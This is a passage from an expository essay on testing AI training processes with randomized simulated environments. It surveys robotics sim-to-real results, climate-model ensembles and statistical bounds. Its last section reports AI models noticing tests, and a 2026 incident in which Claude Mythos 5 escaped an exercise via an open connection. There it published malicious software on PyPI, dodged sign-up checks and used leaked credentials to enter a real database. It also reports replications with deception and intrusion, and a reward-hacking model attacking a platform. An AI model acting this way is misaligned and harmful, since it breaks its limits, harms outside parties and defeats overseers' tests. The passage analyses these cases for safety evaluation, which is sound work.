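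*Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Alghonaim and Johns, 2020) tested such choices more systematically, using 110 real photographs of each of four objects. Training with other objects in the scene and with random background patterns both helped. Backgrounds taken from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did about as badly as plain colours despite being far more varied, so variety alone was not enough. Even the best networks missed the target in very dark or cluttered scenes, or when another object had the same colour.

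They also found that more realistic training images helped. In a separate experiment with known colours and no other objects, they rendered the images at eight levels of quality. The average error across the image plane fell from 4.4 cm at the lowest level to 0.5 cm at the highest, mostly because of added directional lights. Crude images had been good enough for Tobin and colleagues' robot to pick up blocks, but randomization did not remove the need for an accurate simulator.

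### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

Physical contact is harder to simulate than appearance. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a requested orientation. After each success the hand got a new target, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. The simulator varied the block's dimensions by up to 5 percent, friction by up to 30 percent and masses by up to half, along with gravity, joint stiffness and motor strength. The researchers also added delays, slack in the motors and small random pushes on the block to cover effects they couldn't model properly.

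They also removed some unknowns instead of randomizing them. The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but their readings depend partly on air pressure and temperature, which would have been difficult to simulate, so the network received no touch data.

In simulation, the median score was 50, the maximum. In ten trials on the real hand, the median was 13. Those scores ranged from 1 to 50, and only one trial reached the maximum.

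To find out which randomizations mattered, the researchers trained networks with one group of randomizations, or all of them, left out, and gave each network ten real trials. The median score fell from 13 to 2 without the varied physics, to 2 without the added delays and pushes, and to 0 with no randomization. Without simulated sensor noise it was 8.5. With only ten trials each and such widely spread scores, the difference between 13 and 8.5 could easily be chance, but the drop to 0 could not.

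Some failures had causes that the simulator lacked. The edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole in the hand. Nobody had modelled the screw holes, and randomizing friction or mass over a wider range would not have added them. When the researchers tried a ball, the hand managed only a few turns in a row, perhaps because they had not randomized anything to do with rolling.

A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let an algorithm choose the ranges. Training begins in a single simulated environment, calibrated to the real hand, and the distribution of environments grows as the network improves. The algorithm repeatedly sets one parameter, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and measures how well the network does there. It widens the range if the score is above an upper threshold and narrows it if the score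 is below a lower one.

They compared this method with ranges picked by hand, training both networks for about 14 days. In 500 simulated trials, the network with hand-picked ranges averaged 42.5 successes and the other 40.5. In ten trials on the real hand, the network with hand-picked ranges averaged 2.7 and the other 13.3. Anyone who saw only the simulated scores would have chosen the wrong network. The simulated trials used the hand-picked ranges, which favoured the network trained on them. But a company's test of its own process on its own D may be biased in the same way, if its engineers developed the process with that D in mind.

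A larger run with automatic widening reached a real-world median of 42. It also used much more computation, so the wider ranges may not fully explain the result.

The researchers also retested the 2018 network on the hand, which they had modified since, and its median fell from 13 to 2. Ten trials on one hand are evidence only about that hand in that condition, just as more examples from one domain don't replace examples from more domains.

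Training a network to manipulate the Rubik's Cube took about 13,000 years of simulated practice, spread over several months of real time. Ordinary software chose the moves, and the network only carried them out. The best network was tested in 10 real trials, using a cube with internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces. It completed a sequence as long as a full scramble in 2 trials, and at least half of the sequence in 6.

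The clearest comparison with and without randomization comes from a separate network that estimated the cube's position and orientation from camera images. Randomization raised its average orientation error on simulated images from 4 to 6.5 degrees, but reduced its error on real images from 129 to 7.8 degrees.

### The wrong motor

Randomizing a simulator's settings can't help if none of the possible settings make it behave like the real machine. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, found this when they trained a small four-legged robot to trot and gallop. Although they had taken a robot apart and measured and weighed its pieces, controllers that worked in simulation often left the real robot sinking to its feet or unable to lift them.

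The cause was the simulated motor, whose turning force rose in proportion to the electric current, whereas a real motor's force levels off at high currents. The simulator also reported the robot's movements instantly, while the real sensors took time, and this delay made some controllers swing out of control. The researchers corrected the motor model, measured the delay and added it to the simulator. They also randomized the physics and applied random pushes, and the robot then performed both gaits without further training.

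*Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization* (2018) isolates the effect of the motor by both training and testing controllers in simulation. The controllers trained with the simple motor model and then had to walk with the accurate one. A controller designed to be robust tended to sink to the ground, much as the real robot had. A method that also adjusted its strategy in the new environment overcame the error, but only because it had access to that environment.

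A system can fail in reality because of an unknown that its designers identified and randomized in simulation. Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, trained a robot arm to push a box to within 3 cm of a target. They randomized the box's mass, its friction against the table and the tool, its starting position and the tracking system's errors. They then tested each network on the real robot 60 times, with five attempts at each combination of three surfaces and four boxes. With ordinary domain randomization, the arm succeeded in 93 percent of simulated attempts and 69 percent of real ones.

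In a harder version, the weight inside the box could also be off-centre. The simulator randomized this too, but success fell to 68 percent in simulation and 32 percent in reality. The real boxes' masses were well within the simulated range, so unusually heavy or light boxes did not cause the drop.

The task was difficult partly because the network had to choose its pushes without information about where the weight was. Iannotta and colleagues gave other networks an estimate of the box's hidden properties, which a separate network computed from recent movements. The version with the best average results succeeded in 78 percent of real attempts with the weight in the centre and 48 percent with it off-centre. The 2018 hand had benefited similarly from a network with memory, which had a median of 13 in real trials, compared with 3 and 3.5 for two networks without memory.

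### Can a distribution be too wide?

Wide ranges require more training. The 2018 hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task without randomization, and about 100 years with it. When Akkaya and colleagues fixed the ranges from the start, networks learned more slowly on wider ranges. They suspect that for a hard enough task, training from scratch on very wide ranges would fail, because the network would almost never succeed and would have nothing to learn from.

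Randomizing over a wider range can also reduce performance on the real robot. Iannotta and colleagues cite a study of cloth handling in which randomizing the camera's position helped, but too much randomization could make transfer less successful. A network that must cope with every possible friction may move more cautiously than the real friction requires. In an extreme theoretical case from Chen and colleagues, a robot never tries the better action because that action would be a mistake in most of the simulated worlds.

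Yet the automatically widened ranges were broader than the manually chosen ones, and the robot hand did best with the broadest. Wide ranges seem to have worked here because they grew only when the network could handle them. Most of the harm from wide ranges also comes from making one network handle everything, which Kalai's proposal would not do, although a wide D can still lower coverage of the real environment.

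### The record up to 2026

Newer robots have done much harder tasks. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works up to November 2026, describes a humanoid that walked outdoors after training only in simulation. It also describes a drone that used corrections from real flights to beat human world champions at racing. Many recent systems do not rely on randomization alone. Some use measurements to correct the simulator, and others infer the robot's actual conditions while it is running.

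Cloth, rope and other soft objects remain difficult. In one experiment that He and Xu describe, a robot trained with randomized images and physics succeeded about 90 percent of the time at its easiest cloth task, but about 40 percent at diagonal folding and 47 percent at hanging. They conclude that for such objects, changing what the robot carries over from simulation helped more than randomizing the simulation more. It can carry over a way of recognising matching points on a cloth, for example, instead of a complete controller. But they warn that the experiments differ too much to rank the methods.

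He and Xu also graded the evidence for one claim in each of 185 papers. In 145 of them, the experiment isolated the effect of what the researchers transferred. Only 15 of those also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition. They chose the papers by hand, so these shares don't describe the whole field. The sample probably also favors successes, since researchers are less likely to publish a paper about a randomized simulator that failed.

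### Software agents that use tools

Language models now often act as agents, using tools such as a program that searches a database or sends a message. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to these agents. It starts with 199 tasks in which a model must call the right tool with the right inputs, and disturbs them in 22 ways. Each disturbance corresponds to a bug that software developers have reported or a problem documented in published research.

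Across 21 models, typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding a second tool with the same name as the right one, or a wrong tool with a similar function, usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading names and descriptions reduced it by about 40 points on average, and an error message in reply to the first tool call, such as a timeout, reduced it by about 30. Larger models didn't consistently handle these last two problems better. The models had up to 32 billion parameters, apart from OpenAI's o4-mini, whose size is not public, so the results may not hold for the much stronger systems of late 2026.

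The researchers then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed tasks and compared it with one trained the same way on clean tasks. The loss from misleading names and descriptions fell from 45 to 33 points. The loss from error messages, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, fell from 31.5 to 23. Accuracy on clean tasks stayed about the same. The model seems to have become more persistent, since it was less likely to give up after an error without making another call.

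Another experiment comes close to testing the effect of missing features. The model trained on clean tasks solved 18.8 percent of the tasks with misleading names and descriptions. Training on the other disturbances raised this to 23 percent, and including misleading names and descriptions in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 percent. So training on the other disturbances alone produced a little over a third of the improvement, and the rest required someone to anticipate the problem and include it.

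This is encouraging, but the test cases that stood in for reality were also constructed. For instance, in every test with an error message, the error came at the first call. Zhou and colleagues tested transfer between two distributions they had designed, and did not measure how often the trained model failed for actual users.

### Tables drawn from a prior

The most striking success outside robotics is TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues described it in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (*Nature*, 2025). They trained it on millions of synthetic tables. To make each one, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, generates rows of data from it, and hides some of the values for TabPFN to predict. Given a real table with missing answers, TabPFN fills them in without further training.

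TabPFN did better on average than the leading methods across 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, all real tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In classification, it needed 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest alternatives that had been tuned for four hours. Its successor, TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. The developers also offer a version of it further trained on real tables.

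TabPFN resembles Kalai's proposal more closely than the robots do. It learns from the completed rows of each new table, so each dataset tests a way of learning rather than a fixed set of answers. Real tables are also plentiful, so researchers can keep testing on new ones. But the 57 datasets came from public benchmarks and were not a random sample of the tables people will use, and a method with a better average can still do poorly on some tables.

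### Where the method has worked

In the clearest successes, the designers could list the unknowns, such as lighting, friction and delays. The failures often involved something they had not listed, such as screw holes or a motor whose force levels off. Listing an unknown did not always prevent failure, as the off-centre box shows.

Designers also learned a great deal from real trials before the ones they reported, so a simulation's distribution can reflect months of experience with the real machine even if the network trained on no real data. Akkaya and colleagues write that the 2018 hand had needed "a significant amount of manual tuning", with repeated checks on the robot. Tan and colleagues discovered the motor problem because a real robot sank to the floor. Zhou and colleagues took their disturbances from failures that had already happened.

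None of these works derived a bound on real failures from simulated ones, but their results indicate how such a bound would have fared.

| Work and task | Simulated result | Real result | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin and colleagues, locating an object | error of 0.3–0.5 cm | error of about 1.5 cm | 480 photographs |
| Andrychowicz and colleagues, turning a block | median of 50 | median of 13 | 10 |
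| Akkaya and colleagues, the same task, hand-picked ranges | median of 50 | median of 1 | 10 |
| Akkaya and colleagues, the same task, largest automatic run | median of 50 | median of 42 | 10 |
| Iannotta and colleagues, pushing a box | 93% success | 69% success | 60 per network |
| Iannotta and colleagues, pushing an off-centre box | 68% success | 32% success | 60 per network |

The pushing robot failed in 7 percent of simulated attempts and 31 percent of real ones. The failure rates of two distributions can't differ by more than the total variation distance between them, so the distance between simulated and real attempts must have been at least about 0.24. With the off-centre box, it was at least 0.36. The other bound, which multiplies the simulated failure rate by a factor B, would have required B to be at least 4.4 for the ordinary box. These figures are rough, but they come from a simple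 task in which the simulation of the robot was detailed and the designers had anticipated the masses of the real boxes. The researchers could calculate them only after the 60 real attempts.

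## How far can real data test or correct the distribution?

Developers can also use real data before the final trials to check an environment distribution, to fit it, or to do without it. Data from one town can be enough to reject a poor generator. Fitting a generator requires detailed recordings from that town, and a bound that doesn't depend on a generator requires data from many real towns.

### Does the real town look like another draw?

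Statisticians often test a proposed distribution with a prior predictive check, which compares draws from the distribution with observed data. The robot company could draw 300 towns from D, count the cyclists per hour in each, and rank the real town's count among them. If the real town were exchangeable with the others, its count would be equally likely to take any of the 301 positions. It would be among the three highest or three lowest only 2 percent of the time, so a count that extreme suggests the generator is wrong about cyclists.

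Each feature gives the company only one position. If it compares 20 unrelated features and treats the most extreme 5 percent of positions as a warning, even a perfect generator has a 64 percent chance of triggering at least one warning. The engineers will also want to correct the generator whenever a feature looks wrong, so, as with reused test towns, they need to set some features aside for a final check.

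### Climate models as a sample of possible worlds

Climate scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. They have one real climate and a few dozen computer models of it, called an ensemble. They use the spread of the models' results to express uncertainty about the future, even though the models were not drawn at random from a population of possible climates.

*On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) describes two ways to justify this and finds neither entirely satisfactory. One is to treat each model as the true climate plus an error, so that the errors should cancel as scientists average more models. The other is to treat the real climate as one more model, exchangeable with the rest. Kalai's "plausible sample" rests on this second assumption.

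The choice affects estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For one set of models, the first approach gives a 90 percent range of 2.7 to 3.4°C and the second gives 2.1 to 4.4°C. Observations are evidence against the first approach, because the average of the models doesn't approach the observed climate as the number of models grows.

Annan and Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, therefore tested the second approach on the models that research institutes had contributed to an international comparison called CMIP3. Yokohata, Annan and colleagues (2011), in *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles*, extended the test to more variables and more ensembles. Their tool is the rank histogram, which they build as follows:

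1. They put the observations and the models' results on the same grid of points covering the Earth.
2. They add random noise to the models' results to allow for errors in the observations, which they estimate by comparing two sets of measurements.
3. At each point, they sort the models' values and find the position of the observed value among them. With ten models, there are 11 possible positions.
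4. They add up the area of the Earth's surface that falls in each position, and plot the 11 shares.

If the real climate is indistinguishable from the models, each position should cover about one eleventh of the Earth. A U-shaped plot means the models agree too closely, so reality often falls at the edge of their range or outside it. A dome means their range is too wide, and a slope means they are generally too high or too low.

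Annan and Hargreaves found the CMIP3 ensemble of climate models reasonably reliable on large scales for temperature, rainfall and air pressure. Yokohata and colleagues examined two versions of the ensemble and nine variables, plus the temperature trend where it was available. Only one plot was significantly uneven, about what you would expect by chance from so many tests. If anything, the range of the models was slightly too wide.

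The results were worse for four ensembles that each came from a single model, with different values for its uncertain settings. In one ensemble, eight variables failed the test. Air pressure and the sunlight reflected from cloudless skies failed in all four, and over much of the Earth their observed values were outside the simulated range. Yokohata and colleagues suggest that this was because most of the varied settings concerned clouds, which have little effect on either variable.

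Domain randomization varies the settings of one simulator. In this comparison, that left reality outside the simulated range in ways that a collection of separately built models did not. A robot company building D might therefore do better to commission generators from several independent teams than to add more settings to its own. The climate teams weren't fully independent, though, since some of their models share components.

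### What a flat histogram can hide

The test can easily miss a problem. The grid has thousands of points, but neighbouring points have similar weather. Yokohata and colleagues estimate that a global map contains only about five to ten independent pieces of information. Suppose reality falls outside the range of ten models at 36 percent of places, twice the expected 18 percent. With ten independent places, a simple count at the usual 5 percent significance level would detect this only about 28 percent of the time.

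A flat plot can also come from errors that cancel. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) notes that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms and reliable ones can produce uneven histograms. If a generator makes traffic too heavy in hilly districts and too light in flat ones, the errors may cancel when the districts are plotted together. The test also checks one variable at a time, so it can miss a generator that produces the right amount of snow and the right number of cyclists but never puts cyclists on a snowy road.

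van Oldenborgh, Doblas Reyes and colleagues (2013), in *Reliability of regional climate model trends*, found a serious case of this in CMIP5, the next generation of models. They compared local temperature trends from 1950 to 2011 with those in 37 models. The histogram was flat to within chance. But the models also disagreed about how much the whole planet warms, and this disagreement widened the range of trends at every point. When van Oldenborgh and colleagues divided each model's local trend by its own global warming, to isolate the regional pattern, reality fell outside the range far too often. The range had been "large enough for the wrong reason". Rainfall trends failed by either measure.

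If one generation of models passes the test, the next may still fail it. In Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), climate researchers report that 18 percent of the newer CMIP6 models have a climate sensitivity above 5°C. A review of observations, ancient climates and physical processes had put the 90 percent range at 2.2 to 4.9°C. As a result, the plain average of the models gives 0.2 to 0.7°C more warming by 2100 than the assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which adjusts the models to fit other evidence. The researchers closely reproduced the panel's global figures by leaving out models that warm too quickly or too slowly, about 40 percent of the total.

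This corrected an invented distribution, which was possible because the climate has left a long record. A robot company could likewise discard simulated towns whose accident rates don't resemble any real town's, as long as it does so before the test and without looking at how the process performs in them. But climate scientists had independent evidence about the number that mattered most, and the company may not know which number matters most in its case.

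Climate models also show that a simulator can get the main result right and still be wrong about much else. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw et al., 2025) reports that most models accurately reproduce the rise in global temperature. Yet in most simulations the temperature contrast across the tropical Pacific weakens, when it has actually strengthened. Some earlier models reproduced the loss of Arctic sea ice only in runs where the planet warmed more than it really did. CMIP (2026), the project that coordinates comparisons of climate models, still reports significant issues with the models' historical trends.

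All these checks use past data. Yokohata and colleagues warn that a model that matches past observations may still be unreliable about the future. The robot company's records describe the town before any robots arrived, so a generator can match them perfectly and still be wrong about how children behave around a delivery robot.

### Fitting the simulator to recordings

With detailed recordings from the real environment, developers can estimate the distribution instead of inventing it. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that does this for a robot. The data are transitions, each made up of the robot's state, the action it took and the state that followed. The method assumes that the simulator's unknown settings, such as masses and friction, follow a bell-shaped distribution, and picks the mean and spread that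 make the recorded transitions most probable. Developers then train the robot's policy on simulators whose settings are drawn from the fitted distribution.

Their Theorem 1 proves that this estimate is consistent. As the number of transitions grows, the fitted mean approaches the true settings and the fitted spread approaches zero, in the sense that the chance of any given error becomes as small as one likes. The proof needs the following assumptions:

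- Some choice of settings makes the simulator behave exactly like the real system.
- The simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the settings.
- The search covers a limited range of settings.
- Every recorded transition has a probability above some fixed minimum under every distribution in the search.
- Only the true settings, with no spread, reproduce the real system's behaviour in the situations that the data cover.

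Fickinger and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth with probability 1 under a further condition on how fast the probabilities can change. Neither result is a safety bound, and Theorem 1 doesn't specify how many transitions are enough.

The shrinking spread matters for Kalai's proposal. A distribution fitted this way represents the developers' uncertainty about one real system, so with enough data it narrows to a single simulator. If the first assumption holds, a test in that simulator is as good as a test in reality. If it doesn't, the developers have the single wrong simulator that Kalai warned about, and the data will have made them more confident in it. For example, a fitting method would still have chosen some motor strength for the four-legged robot, even though its motor model was wrong.

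The last assumption is just as hard to satisfy in practice. Suppose the company's recordings contain only gentle braking on dry roads. Many values for tyre grip would fit them equally well but lead to very different emergency stops. Another million transitions of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish between them.

Real data can show that a simulator violates the requirement that every transition be possible. If the simulator gives zero probability to an ambulance on a call without its siren, a single recording of a silent ambulance proves the simulator wrong. The company would notice only if its simulator covered sound and its recordings included the night. Many simulators also allow for random noise, so the fitting method might attribute the silence to a faulty microphone.

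A few measurements of the real system can help more than wide randomization. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained controllers for a pendulum whose mass and length were hidden, using a second simulator in place of the real pendulum. Without any measurements, the controllers scored about −771, where higher is better. Randomizing over a wide range that included the true values raised the score only to −749. Ten short recordings of the pendulum under random pushes raised it to −344, and 40 more brought almost no further improvement. Once any recordings were available, training on a range around the values estimated from them did worse than training on those estimates alone.

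Rizvi and Tomar point out that they chose a favourable case, with only two unknowns and a simulator that could match the target exactly. Their advice that developers should measure what they can and randomize the rest still applies to building D.

### Sampling real environments

A company that can collect many real environments doesn't need a generator to get a bound. *PAC-Bayes Control* assumes that environments are drawn independently from a distribution that can be unknown. The developers only need example environments from it and a way to measure how a policy performs in each one, either in simulation or on the real robot.

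The method produces a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy, and the robot picks one at random. Before seeing any of the N environments, the developers choose a starting distribution, called the prior. They then adjust it to do well in those environments. With probability at least 1 − delta,

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in the N environments + √((R + ln(2√N/delta)) / (2N))

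where R is the relative entropy between the adjusted distribution and the prior. It measures how far the developers moved away from their starting point. The last term is the price of using the same environments for learning and for the guarantee. With 1,000 environments and a delta of 5 percent, it is 6 percentage points if they didn't move at all and nearly 12 points if R is 20.

A sharper version of the formula gives a much lower limit on the failure rate when failures are rare. If there are no failures in the 1,000 environments and R is 20, the limit is 2.7 percent. For a policy fixed in advance, the same result would give a limit of 0.3 percent. Developers may therefore prefer to train on one set of environments and test on another when they can.

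In simulation, the method guaranteed that a wheeled robot would cross at least 87.9 percent of new obstacle courses without a collision, after training on 1,000 courses. For a robot arm trained on 2,000 objects, the guaranteed rate of successful grasps was 70.6 percent. The researchers then trained a small drone on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses, which gave a guarantee of 88.6 percent, and flew it through real courses inside a netted area. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

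Eighteen successes in 20 is a good result, but it only weakly confirms the guarantee. With 95 percent confidence, it rules out only success rates below about 72 percent. Because the training courses were simulated, the guarantee covered only further simulated courses, not the real ones.

The formula also suggests a safer way to use a simulator, which is to build the prior. The bound holds for any prior, however unrealistic, so developers can train policies in thousands of generated towns, use the result as the prior and then adjust it on real towns. If the generator is good, the policies will need little adjustment, so R will be small and the bound will be tight. If the generator is bad, the bound will be loose but still valid. The ban on night sirens would then show up as failures in the real towns that have it.

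Control engineers have a related result called scenario optimisation. Suppose the company designs its robot by choosing five numbers, such as a top speed and a following distance, so that every safety limit holds in all the sampled towns. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that any blend of two acceptable designs is acceptable, about 910 towns are enough to be 95 percent confident that the design fails in at most 1 percent of new ones, compared with 300 for a design fixed in advance. The number of towns needed depends on how many values the engineers choose, not on the distribution of towns. But training a neural network isn't a convex problem, and it involves far more than five numbers.

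A valid bound can also help detect a change in the distribution. If the drone's new courses come from the training distribution, it should fail in at most 11.4 percent of them. The probability of six or more failures in 20 flights would then be about 2 percent, so a team that saw six should suspect that the courses have changed. The two failures it did see gave no reason to suspect this. Because only failures can reveal a change, this test is much better suited to a drone flying into a net than to a system whose first serious failure is a disaster.

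*PAC-Bayes Control* also gives a bound for new environments from a somewhat different distribution, but the basic form of this bound never falls below 37 percent when each run either succeeds or fails. To apply any of these results to Kalai's proposal, a company would have to run its whole training process from scratch in each real town.

### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Real trials are expensive, so it is tempting to stretch them with simulation. One sound way to do so is to run matched pairs. The company picks some real towns at random, tests its robots there, and also simulates those same towns. It then simulates thousands of other real towns from their maps and records, without visiting them. Its estimate is

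failure rate in the simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched pairs

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. The second term corrects the first, so the estimate is right on average even if the simulator is poor. The correction works only if both groups of towns come from the same real population. Invented towns can't replace the ones the company didn't visit.

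The method saves the most real trials when failures are common and the simulator is good. Suppose the robots fail in 30 percent of towns and the company wants a standard error of 5 percentage points. Without a simulator, it would need 84 real trials. If the simulation gives the same result as reality in 95 percent of towns, with errors equally common in both directions, about 20 matched pairs are enough.

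For rare failures, the advantage disappears. If the robots fail in one town in 1,000 and the simulator is wrong in one town in 100, the simulator's mistakes cause most of the differences between real and simulated results. The corrected estimate then has about ten times the variance of one from the real trials alone. The company can avoid this by giving the simulations less weight, but then it must rely on real trials again.

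Suppose tests in 300 simulated towns and 30 matched real towns all pass. A real failure either also happens in the simulation or is one that the simulation misses. The simulated tests put an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate of the first kind. Only the 30 matched pairs provide evidence about the second kind, and they bound its rate at about 10 percent. The combined bound is 11 percent, slightly worse than the 10 percent the company would get from the 30 real tests alone. To get a tighter bound, the company must assume something about how often its simulator misses a failure.

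### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are well suited to real-world testing. A developer can run many of them at once, most failures harm only a few people, and the results can be compared with good records of human driving. Even so, testing them requires a very large amount of driving.

In 2016, RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether developers could establish the safety of self-driving cars by test-driving them. Tens of thousands of people die on US roads each year, but people there drive nearly 3 trillion miles, so deaths per mile are rare. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse than this, a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. As with the clean towns, this number comes from dividing 3 by the rate, here 0.0000000109 deaths per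 mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and ten raise it to almost 1.6 billion. Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes even more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the improved cars about 43, a difference just large enough to distinguish from chance.

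*Automated Driving System Safety* criticizes such estimates for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for counts from zero to ten. For example, a bell-curve calculation suggests that a fleet with half the human death rate would need about 500 million miles to demonstrate an improvement, while an exact calculation gives about 1.1 billion.

A large commercial service could reach these numbers. If 3,000 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 275 million miles in less than two years. But adding up those miles assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same, and over two years a company will change its software many times and expand into new cities. The human figure also covers every kind of road and weather, while a driverless service may operate only on mapped city streets, so comparing the two directly treats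 different driving conditions as equivalent.

Developers can learn faster from injuries than from deaths because injuries are about 70 times as common. American drivers caused 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough evidence that a driverless fleet matches that rate. Inferring the fleet's death rate from its injury rate requires assuming that the same share of injuries would be fatal, which may be wrong because driverless cars may crash in different ways. For example, a fleet with 20 injuries per 100 million miles would have about a quarter of the human injury rate, but if one in ten of those injuries were fatal, its death rate would be nearly twice that of human drivers.

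A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* argues that RAND's question is unrealistic because it ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. Suppose engineers see a 90 percent chance that their car has a tenth of the human death rate and a 10 percent chance that it matches the human rate. About 76 million miles without a death would raise their confidence in the lower rate to 95 percent. This is much less than RAND's 275 million miles, but it depends on the engineers' initial 90 percent estimate, which may rest partly on simulation.

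Companies can gather this evidence only because the world survives each crash. After a death, they can ground the fleet, find the fault and start counting again. They could not repeat this process with a failure that affects the whole world. To show with 95 percent confidence that the annual chance of such a failure is below 0.1 percent, people would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without one.

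## What changes when the training process of an advanced AI is tested?

The arithmetic behind 300 clean towns applies both to delivery robots and to an AI that could run the company selling them. But an advanced AI costs far more to train, its simulated worlds must contain people and institutions as well as streets, and it may notice that it is being tested. Incidents in 2026 gave unusually direct evidence about whether AI models notice tests, because models meant to stay inside simulated exercises reached real computers.

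### The cost of 300 training runs

Kalai acknowledges the expense but gives no figure. If one training run costs $100 million, 300 runs cost $30 billion, not counting the simulated worlds. A team that plans for ten repairs, with new simulated worlds each time, may need 5,900 runs, at a cost of $590 billion. Whatever a run costs, a company that does 300 test runs can spend only 1/301 of a fixed budget on the model it will use, while a competitor that skips the tests can spend the whole budget on its model.

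Each world also needs its own training data. A delivery robot can learn from maps and recordings of a town, but a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, and someone would have to generate a comparable amount for every world. Testing fewer worlds saves money but quickly weakens the result. Thirty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 9.5 percent, and ten rule out only rates above 26 percent.

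The company could save money by testing the process on small models. If each costs 1 percent as much to train as the real one, 300 runs cost three times as much as the real run instead of 300 times. But the company must then assume that the process fails no more often at full size. Kalai's bound doesn't support this assumption, because it applies to one fixed process, and changing the model's size changes the process.

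Behaviour can change a lot within one training run. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on models that notice tests, describes a large run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2 percent at an early checkpoint to 20.6 percent at a late one. But more capable models don't always behave worse. When the AI company Anthropic (2026) compared several of its models after a series of security incidents, the most capable, Claude Mythos 5.1, was among the least likely to explain away inconvenient evidence.

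The company could train models of several sizes and extrapolate their failure rates to the largest model, but this works only for failures that small models can already commit. If taking over a simulated government requires abilities that only the largest model has, the failure rate is zero at every smaller size, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Another way to save money is to run the expensive early training once and repeat only the last part. Anthropic did this while investigating Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in its most worrying incident. It took a version from midway through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and continued the training with more exercises that teach respect for limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the retrained model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5. But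 if a fault arises in the shared early training, all 300 versions have it, so such runs provide evidence mainly about the later training.

An earlier decision about Mythos 5 shows why repeated runs would still be valuable. Anthropic had trained one version with an early set of these exercises and another without them. The second did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between runs. With only one run of each process, Anthropic could not tell whether the second process was worse or its run was unlucky. Employees found the second version more usable, so it became Mythos 5, a decision Anthropic now considers a mistake.

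### What the simulated world must contain

A training process can fail a test only if the simulated world makes that failure possible. In one security exercise, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Mythos 5 decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, under a name that a simulated employee would install.

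To register on PyPI, the model needed an email address, and it wanted a phone number to get one. It searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the software. One of them leaked its access credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

A simulated world could reproduce this chain of events only if it had a software repository with sign-up rules, an email service that could be used to get around them, companies that automatically install new software to inspect it, and at least one leaky inspection system. It would also have to run for a long time, since the model took almost 1,900 actions. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. None had included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had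 no intended solution within its limits.

Once engineers knew the conditions that led to the behaviour, they could reproduce it easily. Anthropic built similar exercises on a simulated internet, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. These actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system. This is good evidence that simulation can expose a known kind of failure, but Kalai's testers would have to include the right conditions before the first incident.

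Kalai's testers could at least check whether a world is rich enough by putting a bad AI in it. Anthropic simulated an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's current models attacked the platform. On its own, this result could mean that the models were safe or that the simulation was too crude. But a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward attacked in 38 percent of runs, so the simulation allowed the attack. Kalai's testers could include sabotaged training processes as a similar check, but only ones sabotaged in ways that someone has thought of.

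The failure criterion needs to be designed as carefully as the test worlds, because one that is too strict will reject good training processes. A world with millions of inhabitants will have crimes and accidents that the AI did not cause. If the criterion wrongly blames the AI in one world out of 100, a flawless process has only a 5 percent chance of passing a test of 300 worlds. Kalai suggests comparing each world with a copy that has no AI, which would help, though two runs of a complex world can also differ by chance.

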